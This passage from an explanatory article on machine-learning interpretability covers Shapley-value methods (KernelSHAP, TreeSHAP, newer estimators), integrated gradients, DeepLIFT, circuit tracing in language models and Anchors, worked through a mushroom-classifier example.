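where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They then set out three properties for such an explanation. Local accuracy requires φ₀ and the scores to add up to the prediction. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature that is missing from the input being explained, and the earlier methods already satisfied it. Consistency says that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. Their theorem states that only the Shapley values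 have all three properties. It rests on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, who had shown that a condition like consistency can do the work of additivity.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how a method can violate consistency, using two small decision trees for a risk score. In the first, the score is 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and tests for cough first. An older method by Saabas follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each feature with the change in the average score when it is tested. For a person with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in the first tree and only 25 in the second, even though the cough matters more in the second. The Shapley value of the cough rises from 30 to 35. Like Shapley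 values, Saabas's scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average score, but they use only the one order in which the tree tests the features.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people how much of the 60-point difference between the average risk and this person's risk in the first tree they would assign to each symptom. The most common choice was an equal split, the Shapley answer. This is weak support for Shapley values, because the two symptoms play identical roles in that tree and almost any fair rule would split the points equally.

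People sometimes overstate what the theorem proves. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, it assumes that the explanation has the additive form above and that someone has already chosen v, the expected prediction for every set of known features. Both pairs of scores for the foul mushroom, 0.25 and 0.10 or 0.352 and 0.172, are the unique solution for their own v, so the theorem doesn't show which v is better. Lundberg and Lee define v by filling in hidden features from mushrooms that share the known ones (conditional replacement), but for speed their general method assumes that the features are independent, which amounts to marginal replacement.

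### KernelSHAP and why a regression works

Twenty-two features have 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets. If each subset required predictions for 100 replacement mushrooms, explaining one mushroom would take over 400 million predictions.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by sampling. To score the odour, their algorithm draws a random order of the features and a random artificial mushroom, then gives that mushroom the real values of all the features that come before the odour in the order. It records how much the prediction changes when the odour also gets its real value. The average of these changes over many draws approaches the Shapley value. In the worst case, it takes about 65,000 draws per feature to bring 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. On the UCI mushroom table, one of their test sets, even the most demanding of their eight kinds of model needed only about 70,000 draws for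 all 22 features together. A neural network trained on this table was still one of the few cases that took more than a minute on their laptop.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general method, estimates all the scores at once. It draws subsets of the features, estimates v for each, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. A subset with s of the n features gets

weight = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

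where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 22 features, a subset that keeps only the odour has a weight of 1/22, or about 0.045, and so does a subset that keeps everything except the odour. A subset that keeps 11 features has a weight of 0.00000025. Unlike in LIME, samples that have lost most of the mushroom's values count as much as those that have kept most of them. For the empty and the full subset the formula gives an infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly.

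The regression reproduces the average over orders because both give the scores the same sum and the same differences. The regression has to match both end points, which fixes the sum, so the fit only determines the differences. The difference between the odour's score and the spore print's depends on subsets that contain one of the two but not the other, and the kernel weights make each of these comparisons count exactly as much as in Shapley's formula. In the two-feature example, the only such comparison is 0.94 − 0.76 = 0.18. The two scores add up to 0.524 and differ by 0.18, so they must be 0.352 and 0.172.

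The regression would give the exact Shapley values if it used all 4,194,304 subsets. A few thousand subsets give estimates, which in Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees were more accurate than those from the older sampling method for the same number of predictions.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper, computes exact scores for decision trees without going through the subsets one by one. If a split tests a known feature, the mushroom goes down one branch. If the feature is hidden, it goes down both, in proportion to the training records that took each branch. TreeSHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together and tracks what share of them reaches each end point, separately for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. By additivity, a forest's scores are the averages of its trees' scores.

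For n features and T trees, each with at most L end points and D levels of questions, this method cuts the computing time from the order of T·L·2ⁿ to the order of T·L·D². With 22 features and ten levels, that replaces a factor of about four million with a factor of 100. In the researchers' test, explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees with ten levels and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

The two-feature example shows a strange side effect of how this version treats hidden features. Two trees, one splitting on odour first and the other on spore print, can both reproduce the model's four probabilities exactly, so they make the same prediction for every mushroom.

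| Calculation | Odour score | Spore print score |
|---|---|---|
| marginal replacement, either tree | 0.352 | 0.172 |
| 2018 TreeSHAP, tree asks about odour first | 0.377 | 0.147 |
| 2018 TreeSHAP, tree asks about spore print first | 0.252 | 0.272 |

In the first tree, the question about the spore print comes after the mushroom has gone down the foul branch, where 36 of the 40 training mushrooms have chocolate spores. The expected prediction with only the odour known is therefore 0.99 instead of 0.94. The odour question has a similar effect in the second tree when the spore print is known. The two trees have different top features even though they make the same predictions, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour rather than how its trees grew. A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses marginal replacement and gives the first row for both trees.

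### Probability or log-odds

A classifier's output can be expressed as a probability or as log-odds, and the choice affects the scores. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. Random forests average probabilities, so their TreeSHAP scores are normally in units of probability. Boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the ones before it, usually add up log-odds and convert the total to a probability, so their scores are normally in log-odds. A waterfall chart for such a model may therefore end at a log-odds value of 4.6 instead of a probability of 0.99.

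A probability of 1.00 has infinite log-odds, so the two-feature example uses 0.99 here instead. The scores on the two scales are as follows.

| Scale | Average | Odour score | Spore print score | Output for this mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | 0.472 | 0.349 | 0.169 | 0.99 |
| log-odds | 0.528 | 2.571 | 1.496 | 4.595 |

The spore print's share of the gap rises from 33% to 37%. The individual scores can't be converted from one scale to the other. Even the averages don't match, since the average log-odds of 0.528 correspond to a probability of 0.63, while the average probability is 0.47.

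The scale also changes how much the two features seem to overlap. In probabilities, a foul odour adds 0.80 when the spores are brown but only 0.39 when they are chocolate. In log-odds, it adds nearly the same amount in both cases (4.39 and 4.19). Most of the overlap arises because a probability can't go above 1, so someone working in log-odds could reasonably call the two effects almost independent.

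When a prediction is near certainty, a small change in probability can change a log-odds score a lot. If the model's prediction for foul mushrooms with chocolate spores were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the odour's score would rise from 2.57 to 3.31, but most people who use a mushroom classifier would not care about the difference between those predictions. Probabilities are usually easier to act on, while log-odds better show what pushes a prediction that is already close to 0 or 1.

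### More accurate estimates from fewer predictions

Trees have exact methods, but most other models still depend on estimates, and much of the recent work tries to get better estimates from the same number of predictions. KernelSHAP draws subsets in proportion to the kernel weights, which Musco and Witter (2024) call a heuristic choice in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Their method, Leverage SHAP, instead draws subsets in proportion to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much one row of data can influence a regression. Here the leverage score of a subset with s of the n features is 1 / C(n, s), so Leverage SHAP picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. With 22 features, subsets with 1 or 21 features make up about 29% of KernelSHAP's draws but only 10% of Leverage SHAP's.

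On eight datasets, this roughly halved the error compared with the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. With ten subsets per feature, the mean error fell from 0.0104 to 0.0042 on a table of census records, and from 0.0231 to 0.0139 on a table about communities. These are squared errors, relative to the size of the scores, so halving them reduces the typical error in a score by about 30%. Musco and Witter also prove that on the order of n log n subsets are enough for a nearly optimal fit, though the error in the scores also depends on how closely a linear model can match v.

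Their experiments used tree models because TreeSHAP could compute exact scores for comparison. *Verified SHAP* (2026) partly extends this comparison to neural networks by providing a way to compute their exact scores. Leverage SHAP beat KernelSHAP on neural networks too, but TreeMSR, an estimator that relies on fitted trees, did well on some datasets and badly on others. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that, for n features, on the order of n log⁴ n subsets are enough for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. For 22 features, the second number is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

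Another simple improvement is paired sampling, in which the algorithm evaluates each sampled subset together with its complement, the subset of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's sample-size tests, this alone cut the error by a factor of about four or more. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works. Shapley values depend only on the difference between each subset's v and its complement's. In the two-feature example, the differences are 0.524 between both features and neither, and 0.18 between the odour alone (0.94) and the spore print alone (0.76). Adding the same amount to 0.94 and 0.76 would not change the scores, so an estimator doesn't need to learn the part of v that a subset and its complement have in common.

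The OddSHAP estimator learns only the part of the prediction function that affects the Shapley values. It fits boosted trees to the sampled subsets, uses them to pick out important combinations of features, and then runs a regression that includes those combinations. *PolySHAP* (2026) had already added combinations to KernelSHAP and obtained more accurate scores, but its regressions become very slow as the number of combinations grows. With 10,000 subsets, OddSHAP's squared error was at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's in every reported case and 62 times lower in the best one, so its typical errors were about 2.5 to 8 times smaller. It also had the best average rank of 11 estimators with about 100 subsets per feature.

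OddSHAP loses its advantage when few predictions are available. With fewer than ten subsets per feature, it skips the regression and returns the scores of its boosted trees. RegressionMSR, which fits trees and then corrects for what they missed, was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks in the comparison. For the mushroom table, a forest has an exact method, and evaluating 10,000 subsets would be practical for a small neural network. In both cases, the choice between two versions of v, which changed the odour's score by 0.10 in the two-feature example, is likely to matter far more than the choice of estimator.

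### Scores for combinations of features

A list with one score per feature hides overlaps. A model in which the foul odour always added 0.352 and the chocolate spore print always added 0.172 would produce the same two scores as the invented model, even though its features don't overlap at all. Lundberg and colleagues therefore extended SHAP to pairs of features. With two features, the interaction is

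v(both) − v(odour) − v(spore print) + v(neither) = 1.00 − 0.94 − 0.76 + 0.476 = −0.224

The negative sign means that the two features together add less than the sum of their separate effects. The odour's main effect is 0.464, the spore print's is 0.284, and the interaction brings the total down to 0.524. The ordinary Shapley values assign half of the −0.224 to each feature. With more than two features, the pair's interaction is an average of this calculation over the subsets of the other features.

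Twenty-two features form 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three, which is manageable. A film review of 300 words has over four million groups of three, and each prediction by a language model takes a lot of computation. To avoid testing them all, *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter and searches for them with a sparse Fourier transform, which recovers a signal with few components from few measurements. It can handle about 1,000 words or other features, but with 100 features it still needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to find combinations of up to five.

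In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs SPEX needs by about a factor of ten. They had noticed that when a language model responds to a combination of words, it usually also responds to smaller combinations within it, a pattern that boosted trees learn well. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits boosted trees to them and extracts the combinations from the trees. It reconstructed the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear model with one weight per word. Running time fell by less than the number of runs, by a factor of about three on one task and five on another. The language models tested had at most eight billion parameters, so much larger models may not show the same pattern.

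*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, the newest of these methods. The method also fits trees, but it computes their interactions with a faster exact formula and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Across 54 datasets, its errors were lower, often by orders of magnitude, than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP to interactions. The correction doesn't always help, because its random error grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the combinations. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features, and for combinations larger than pairs, mainly for models with even fewer. The mushroom table has 22 features, so the correction should help with a pair such as odour and spore print, but it could make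 the estimates worse for groups of three.

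## Scores from the gradients of a neural network

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's outputs, so they need thousands of predictions to explain one mushroom. With a neural network, a program can also calculate derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Training software can already calculate them for all the one-hot columns in a single backward pass from the output to the inputs. This doesn't work for a random forest, because its output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

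The list of derivatives at one input is called the gradient. In the two-feature example, let a be 1 for a foul odour and 0 for none, and let b be 1 for a chocolate spore print and 0 for a brown one. The following formula gives all four of the model's probabilities:

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.4ab

The formula's derivative is 0.8 − 0.4b with respect to the odour, a, and 0.5 − 0.4a with respect to the spore print, b. The foul mushroom with chocolate spores has a = b = 1, so its gradient scores are 0.40 for the odour and 0.10 for the spore print. LIME gave the same scores with its narrowest kernel because the formula is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.

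### Where the gradient vanishes

A classifier network usually computes log-odds and converts them to a probability in its last step. Suppose a network gives a mushroom log-odds of −2 without a foul odour, and the foul odour adds 8. The odour raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.9975. But at log-odds of 6 the probability curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient for the odour is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The odour decided the case but gets a score close to zero, and the score would shrink further if the network became more certain.

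The gradient of the log-odds fixes this example by giving the odour a score of 8. But the same flattening can happen inside the network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1, then stays there. If both inputs are 1, both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output. The mushroom with a foul odour and a green spore print is a similar case, because either feature was enough for the verdict. The plain gradient fails on it, as did the older methods that hid one feature at a time.

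A common variant multiplies each derivative by the input's value. The score is still zero when the derivative is zero, and it can jump after a small change in the input. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for stalk heights up to 10 cm and the excess over 10 cm for taller stalks. A stalk of 9.9 cm gets a score of 0, while a stalk of 10.1 cm gets 10.1, although the unit's output is only 0.1. The remaining −10 comes from a constant inside the unit, which isn't a feature of the mushroom.

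### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve the problem by adding up gradients on the way to the input instead of using only the one at the end. Their method starts from a reference input r, a neutral case that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to, and moves in a straight line to the input x. The score of feature i is

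IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The variable t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature from reference to input. In the saturated example, the line crosses the steep part of the curve at t = 0.25, where the derivative is 2.0. The derivative averages 0.88 over the whole line, which equals the amount by which the odour raised the probability.

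For the two-feature example, take an odourless mushroom with brown spores as the reference. Both a and b then equal t along the line, and the scores are

odour: the average of 0.8 − 0.4t, which is 0.60

spore print: the average of 0.5 − 0.4t, which is 0.30

The scores add up to 0.90, the difference between the model's output for this mushroom (1.00) and for the reference (0.10). Sundararajan and his co-authors call this property completeness. Shapley values follow the same sum rule, except that they use the average prediction in place of the reference's output.

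In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the scores here are 0.59 and 0.29, so they add up to 0.88 instead of 0.90. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to get within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. Under the sum rule, the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, the user needs more points.

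The method rests on two axioms. The first, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom wherever the output is flat. The second, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal scores. Gradients satisfy it because a function has only one derivative, no matter how a network computes the function. The 2018 version of *TreeSHAP* violated it for trees by giving different scores to two trees with identical predictions.

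Many methods satisfy both axioms, so Sundararajan's team needed further arguments for integrated gradients. They cite a theorem by Eric Friedman from research on sharing the costs of a project. If a method must also obey the sum rule, give zero to features that don't affect the function's output, and score a weighted sum of models with the same weighted sum of their scores, it has to accumulate gradients along some path from the reference to the input. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. A method that averages over several paths can also meet all these conditions. The Shapley value does so by averaging over every possible order of changing the features one at a time. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) is a later attempt to find conditions that only integrated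 gradients satisfies.

Sundararajan and his co-authors turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model. If someone removes the top-scoring pixels from an image and the output drops, the cause may be that the network has never encountered an image with holes. Axioms avoid that difficulty, but they can't show whether the scores reflect what a network has learned. Other researchers later approached that question by randomising networks' weights.

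The method has helped find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This was due to a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

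### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a reference but needs only one backward pass. It first runs the reference through the network and records the output of every unit. It then does the same with the real input and works with the differences. If Δx is how far a unit's input has moved from its value under the reference, and Δt is how far the final output has moved, the contributions C must satisfy

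Σ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier version of the work, already included this sum rule. The rule applies at every layer, so the scores of the columns add up to the whole change in output.

DeepLIFT passes contributions backwards using multipliers, which work like derivatives over a finite step. A multiplier is m = C/Δx, where C is the input's contribution and Δx is the input's difference from its reference value. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function of one input, the Rescale rule sets it to Δoutput/Δinput, the average slope between the reference and the case. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products, as the chain rule does with derivatives.

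In the flat network with two inputs of 1, the hidden unit returns max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and the network's output is 1 minus that value. Moving from a reference of zeros to these inputs lowers the sum inside the unit from 1 to −1 and the unit's output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the network's output of 1. For a stalk of 10.1 cm, the Rescale rule gives a score of 0.1 instead of 10.1.

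The shortcut means that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, because multiplying average slopes doesn't generally give the average slope of the whole computation. For example, with non-negative inputs x and y, a network that computes max(0, x − 1 − y) always gives the same output as one that computes max(0, max(0, x − 1) − y). At x = 3 and y = 1, with a reference of zeros, the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. This is a drawback of DeepLIFT for anyone who cares only about a model's behaviour. The extra passes that integrated gradients needs take little computation for a mushroom network, though they may matter more for a large one.

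Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both have trouble with a network that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the reference is zero, they give the first input all the credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider this misleading, because the output would also be zero if the second input were zero. Their RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and averages over the two orders of adding them, as in a small Shapley calculation, so each input gets 0.5. Sundararajan's team knew of the Shapley result in this example and called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their view is reasonable, since raising the second input would not change the output. The right answer depends on whether the user wants to know which input limits the output or which inputs must be nonzero for the output to be nonzero.

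RevealCancel had some advantage in tests by the method's own developers. They simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to recognise the binding patterns of two proteins. When the task was to tell whether both patterns were present, integrated gradients, gradient times input and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear match to one pattern a score of zero or less. RevealCancel corrected these misses. On handwritten digits, RevealCancel also did best at picking pixels whose removal would turn one digit into another. Surprisingly, integrated gradients did about as well on the digits as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is less common in trained networks than the toy examples imply.

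Like Sundararajan's team, the developers had to choose which output to explain, and they recommend the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are the sum of two features, and both are zero in the reference, which gives a probability of 0.5. If one feature contributes 50 and the other contributes nothing, the first gets a probability score of 0.5. If both contribute 100, each gets only 0.25, because they share the same rise from 0.5 to 1. A feature can therefore contribute more and score lower, which makes probability scores hard to compare between mushrooms.

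### The reference input and half-foul mushrooms

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference as the only important setting of DeepLIFT apart from the rule for curves. Lundberg and Lee describe it as a typical, uninformative background value for each feature. A blank background is an obvious choice for a picture of a digit, but there is no obvious choice for a mushroom.

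The seemingly neutral row of zeros doesn't describe any mushroom in one-hot columns, since even an odourless one has a 1 in "odour = none". The network wasn't trained on such rows, so the probability it returns for one may not be sensible. Sundararajan's team used zeros in a similar way for text and acknowledged that the result doesn't correspond to any valid text. They justified this by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, which approach zero as importance falls. That reasoning doesn't apply to one-hot columns, where a common cap shape and an informative odour are both coded as 1.

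Using a real odourless mushroom as the reference avoids this. Two odour columns then change, with "none" falling from 1 to 0 and "foul" rising from 0 to 1, and the score for odour is the sum of these two columns' scores. Integrated gradients still has a problem with the points in between. Halfway along the line, the mushroom is 0.5 foul and 0.5 odourless. No such mushroom exists, and the network never trained on one, but the network's derivatives at these points determine the scores.

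The points between the reference and the mushroom can change the scores a lot, even though no real mushroom lies there. Replacing the term ab in the two-feature formula with ab² leaves the four probabilities the same, since squaring doesn't change 0 or 1, so the two models agree on every mushroom that could exist. But with the odourless, brown-spored reference, the score for odour rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and the score for the spore print falls from 0.30 to 0.23. With a⁹b, the scores are 0.44 and 0.46, which puts the spore print first. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, which only covers networks that agree for all inputs, including impossible ones. DeepLIFT doesn't use the points in between, but its scores depend on how the network computes its output, so it has no clear advantage here.

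The choice of reference also affects the scores directly. The following table uses the original formula and the mushroom with a foul odor and chocolate spores.

| Reference input | Model's output for it | Odour score | Spore print score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| odourless, brown | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| odourless, chocolate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| foul, brown | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
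| population average (0.4, 0.4) | 0.556 | 0.312 | 0.132 | 0.444 |
| each of the 100 mushrooms in turn, averaged | 0.476 | 0.352 | 0.172 | 0.524 |

A feature with the same value in the reference and the input always gets zero, because it doesn't change along the path between them. If both mushrooms have a foul odour, the odour gets zero, however much the network relies on it.

When the reference is the population average, both features start at 0.4 because 40 of the 100 mushrooms have a foul odour and 40 have chocolate spores. Each feature rises by only 0.6, to 1, and the other feature's average value along the line is 0.7, so the odour's score is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.312. Shrikumar's team used a similar reference for DNA, with the background frequencies of the four letters at each position. The model's output for the average mushroom is 0.556, while its average output over real mushrooms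 is 0.476, so the scores add up to less than the Shapley scores do.

The last row averages over references that are all real mushrooms. Expected gradients, an extension of integrated gradients, averages in this way, and DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. In the two-feature example, the averaged scores equal the Shapley values under marginal replacement, but only because the formula is simple. They would differ if the formula were ab². Averaging is still a sensible default for the mushroom table because it replaces one arbitrary starting point with a population the user can specify. However, the lines from these references still pass through half-foul mushrooms.

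People have also tried to define a neutral reference by its output, but they disagree about what that output should be. Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend an output near zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole prediction. They add that this isn't enough, since an imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope could get a zero score for "elephant" and still be a poor reference. For a two-class classifier, others prefer an output of about 0.5, halfway between the verdicts. In the two-feature example, an odourless mushroom with 0.8 chocolate spores and a half-foul mushroom with brown spores both have an output of 0.5. Using the first as the reference gives scores of 0.44 and 0.06, while using the second gives 0.30 and 0.20.

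### The mushroom network of 2019

Ibrahim and colleagues used DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME to explain their network's classifications of the same 1,000 mushrooms. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, they chose a reference for which the network's output was nearly uniform across the classes. They report that the top features varied slightly in weight and rank with other references, but they don't give figures.

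The 1,000 lists were summarised by turning each one into a weighted ranking and measuring how far apart any two rankings were, with disagreements about highly scored features counting more. For each method, a clustering algorithm then divided the lists into three subpopulations and represented each by its most central list. The finding that DeepLIFT ranked the spore print first for 54% of mushrooms comes from this grouping. The subpopulations were otherwise fairly similar, sharing on average eight of their ten highest features under DeepLIFT and seven under integrated gradients. Odour and spore print were among the top five features in every subpopulation for both methods. Under integrated gradients, a less obvious feature, whether the mushrooms grow alone or in groups, was in the top five for 74% of the cases.

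As a check, the group trained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on the same task and compared its global ranking of features with the summaries from the three methods. On average, seven of the top ten features matched, only two or three more than two random lists of ten from the 22 features would share. Ibrahim and his co-authors acknowledge that a mismatch wouldn't prove an explanation wrong, because the trees and the network may rely on different features to reach the same classifications.

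The group compared only the absolute values of the scores, each divided by its list's total. Two mushrooms whose spore prints had scores of +0.3 and −0.3 for poisonous could therefore end up in the same subpopulation, even if the network classified one as poisonous and the other as edible. Comparing the results with Duch's rules, which only identify poisonous mushrooms, would require the signs.

The reference mattered much more in an artificial dataset, where the researchers knew the right answer. It had two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class in one half of the cases, and only B in the other half. Summaries based on LIME divided 2,000 test cases into groups of 953 and 1,047, close to the correct 1,000 each. Integrated gradients gave groups of 610 and 1,390, using a reference that the researchers had searched for to make the output neutral. DeepLIFT's results also varied greatly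 with the reference. One likely reason is that both features ranged from 0 to 2 in the first half and from 3 to 5 in the second, so no single reference could be close to both halves. Mushrooms of very different species may cause the same problem.

### Attribution inside a language model

The 2019 network is tiny by current standards. Researchers studying a large language model often care more about what it computes between input and output than about a score for each input. Such a model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Integrated gradients can show which input tokens raised a logit, but not what the model computed in between.

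*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, therefore scores a model's internal features. These are units of computation that tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the need to name a sport. The researchers call them features, but they aren't columns of a table and nobody specifies them in advance. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns them by imitating certain blocks of the original model, with only a few of its units active at a time. The largest transcoders had 10 million internal features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

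For one prompt, the method works as follows.

1. It puts the transcoder in place of the original blocks and adds an error term for everything the imitation misses, so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
2. It freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the signals between layers.
3. With those frozen, each internal feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The score of the connection from a source s to a target t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to that activity.
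4. It removes the connections and internal features that contribute little to the chosen output token.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active internal features, error terms and output logits. The score on each connection is, in effect, a gradient times an input. Shrikumar's team noted that such a score has an implicit reference of zero. Zero is a natural choice here because an internal feature with no activity is absent. Since the frozen model is linear between internal features, the scores entering each feature add up to its input without integrating gradients along a path.

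The researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to internal features for their first letters, which lead to a feature for producing "DAG". To test graphs like this, the researchers change an internal feature's activity in the original model and check whether the rest of the model responds as expected from the graph. When they reversed the activity of the internal features for the final digit 6 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered 36 + 59 with 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that such tests mostly agreed with the graphs.

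The error terms are a serious weakness of the graphs. Without them or the frozen parts, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original only half the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a graph is exact because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder failed to capture. In one type of circuit it covers, removing the error terms severely disrupts the model, so the readable part can't reproduce the model's behaviour alone. The graphs are also hard to read. Removing minor nodes cuts their number tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds often remain, and researchers group them by hand.

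With attention frozen, the graphs also leave out a word's influence on where the model attends. The word "National" has almost no effect in the "DAG" graph, probably because its influence is mainly of this kind. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to add attention to the graphs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the group's announcements.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for models with public weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used such graphs to study planning, with at most the 7,500 most influential internal features in each graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the graphs to models that process images as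 well as text.

More recent work at Anthropic suggests that people can easily misread an internal feature if they rely on its label alone. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other, which was mostly connected to later features for colour codes in computer code, did nothing. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which feature would change an answer in each of ten groups of similar features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given examples of text that activate each feature, and 0.381 when also given a list of the later features each one connects to. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

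In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a different use of derivatives, the Jacobian lens. It takes the model's internal state at one token and scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly that state disposes the model to produce it, now or later. The derivatives come from 1,000 other prompts, because a derivative from a single prompt mixes what a state generally leads the model to say with how the model uses it in that context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the highest-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers its lists of top-scoring tokens are mostly unreadable.

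## Rules and readable models in place of scores

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods calculate their scores differently, but they all explain a verdict of "poisonous" with a signed number for each feature. Some researchers prefer a rule that lists feature values sufficient to determine the decision. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, recommend training a model that people can read instead of explaining a black-box model.

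### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known method for finding sufficient conditions. It addresses a weakness of LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, which does not show which other inputs an explanation applies to. LIME's explanation of one review might suggest that the word "not" makes a network's prediction more positive, which is true of "not bad" but false of "not good". *Anchors* instead explains a prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the network will almost certainly classify it as positive.

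A rule has to apply to the input x that it explains. Its precision is the share of perturbed samples z satisfying the rule that get the same class as x:

precision(A) = P( class of z = class of x | z satisfies A )

The user sets the precision that a rule must reach, which is 0.95 in the paper's examples. The method can only estimate precision from samples, so it accepts a rule if its true precision is at least 0.95 with high probability. A rule's coverage is the share of perturbed samples that satisfy it. Among rules that are precise enough, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an example in which four words together lead to a positive prediction with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

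In the two-feature example, the foul mushroom with a chocolate spore print has two perfect anchors. The model gives every foul mushroom at least a 0.90 probability of being poisonous, so "odour = foul" alone guarantees that it classifies the mushroom as poisonous. It gives every mushroom with chocolate spores at least 0.60, so "spore print = chocolate" guarantees the same classification. Each rule covers 40 of the 100 mushrooms. The method returns only one rule, and its criteria don't favour either.

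With 22 features, a mushroom has over four million possible rules, so the method builds one up step by step.

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every sample satisfies.
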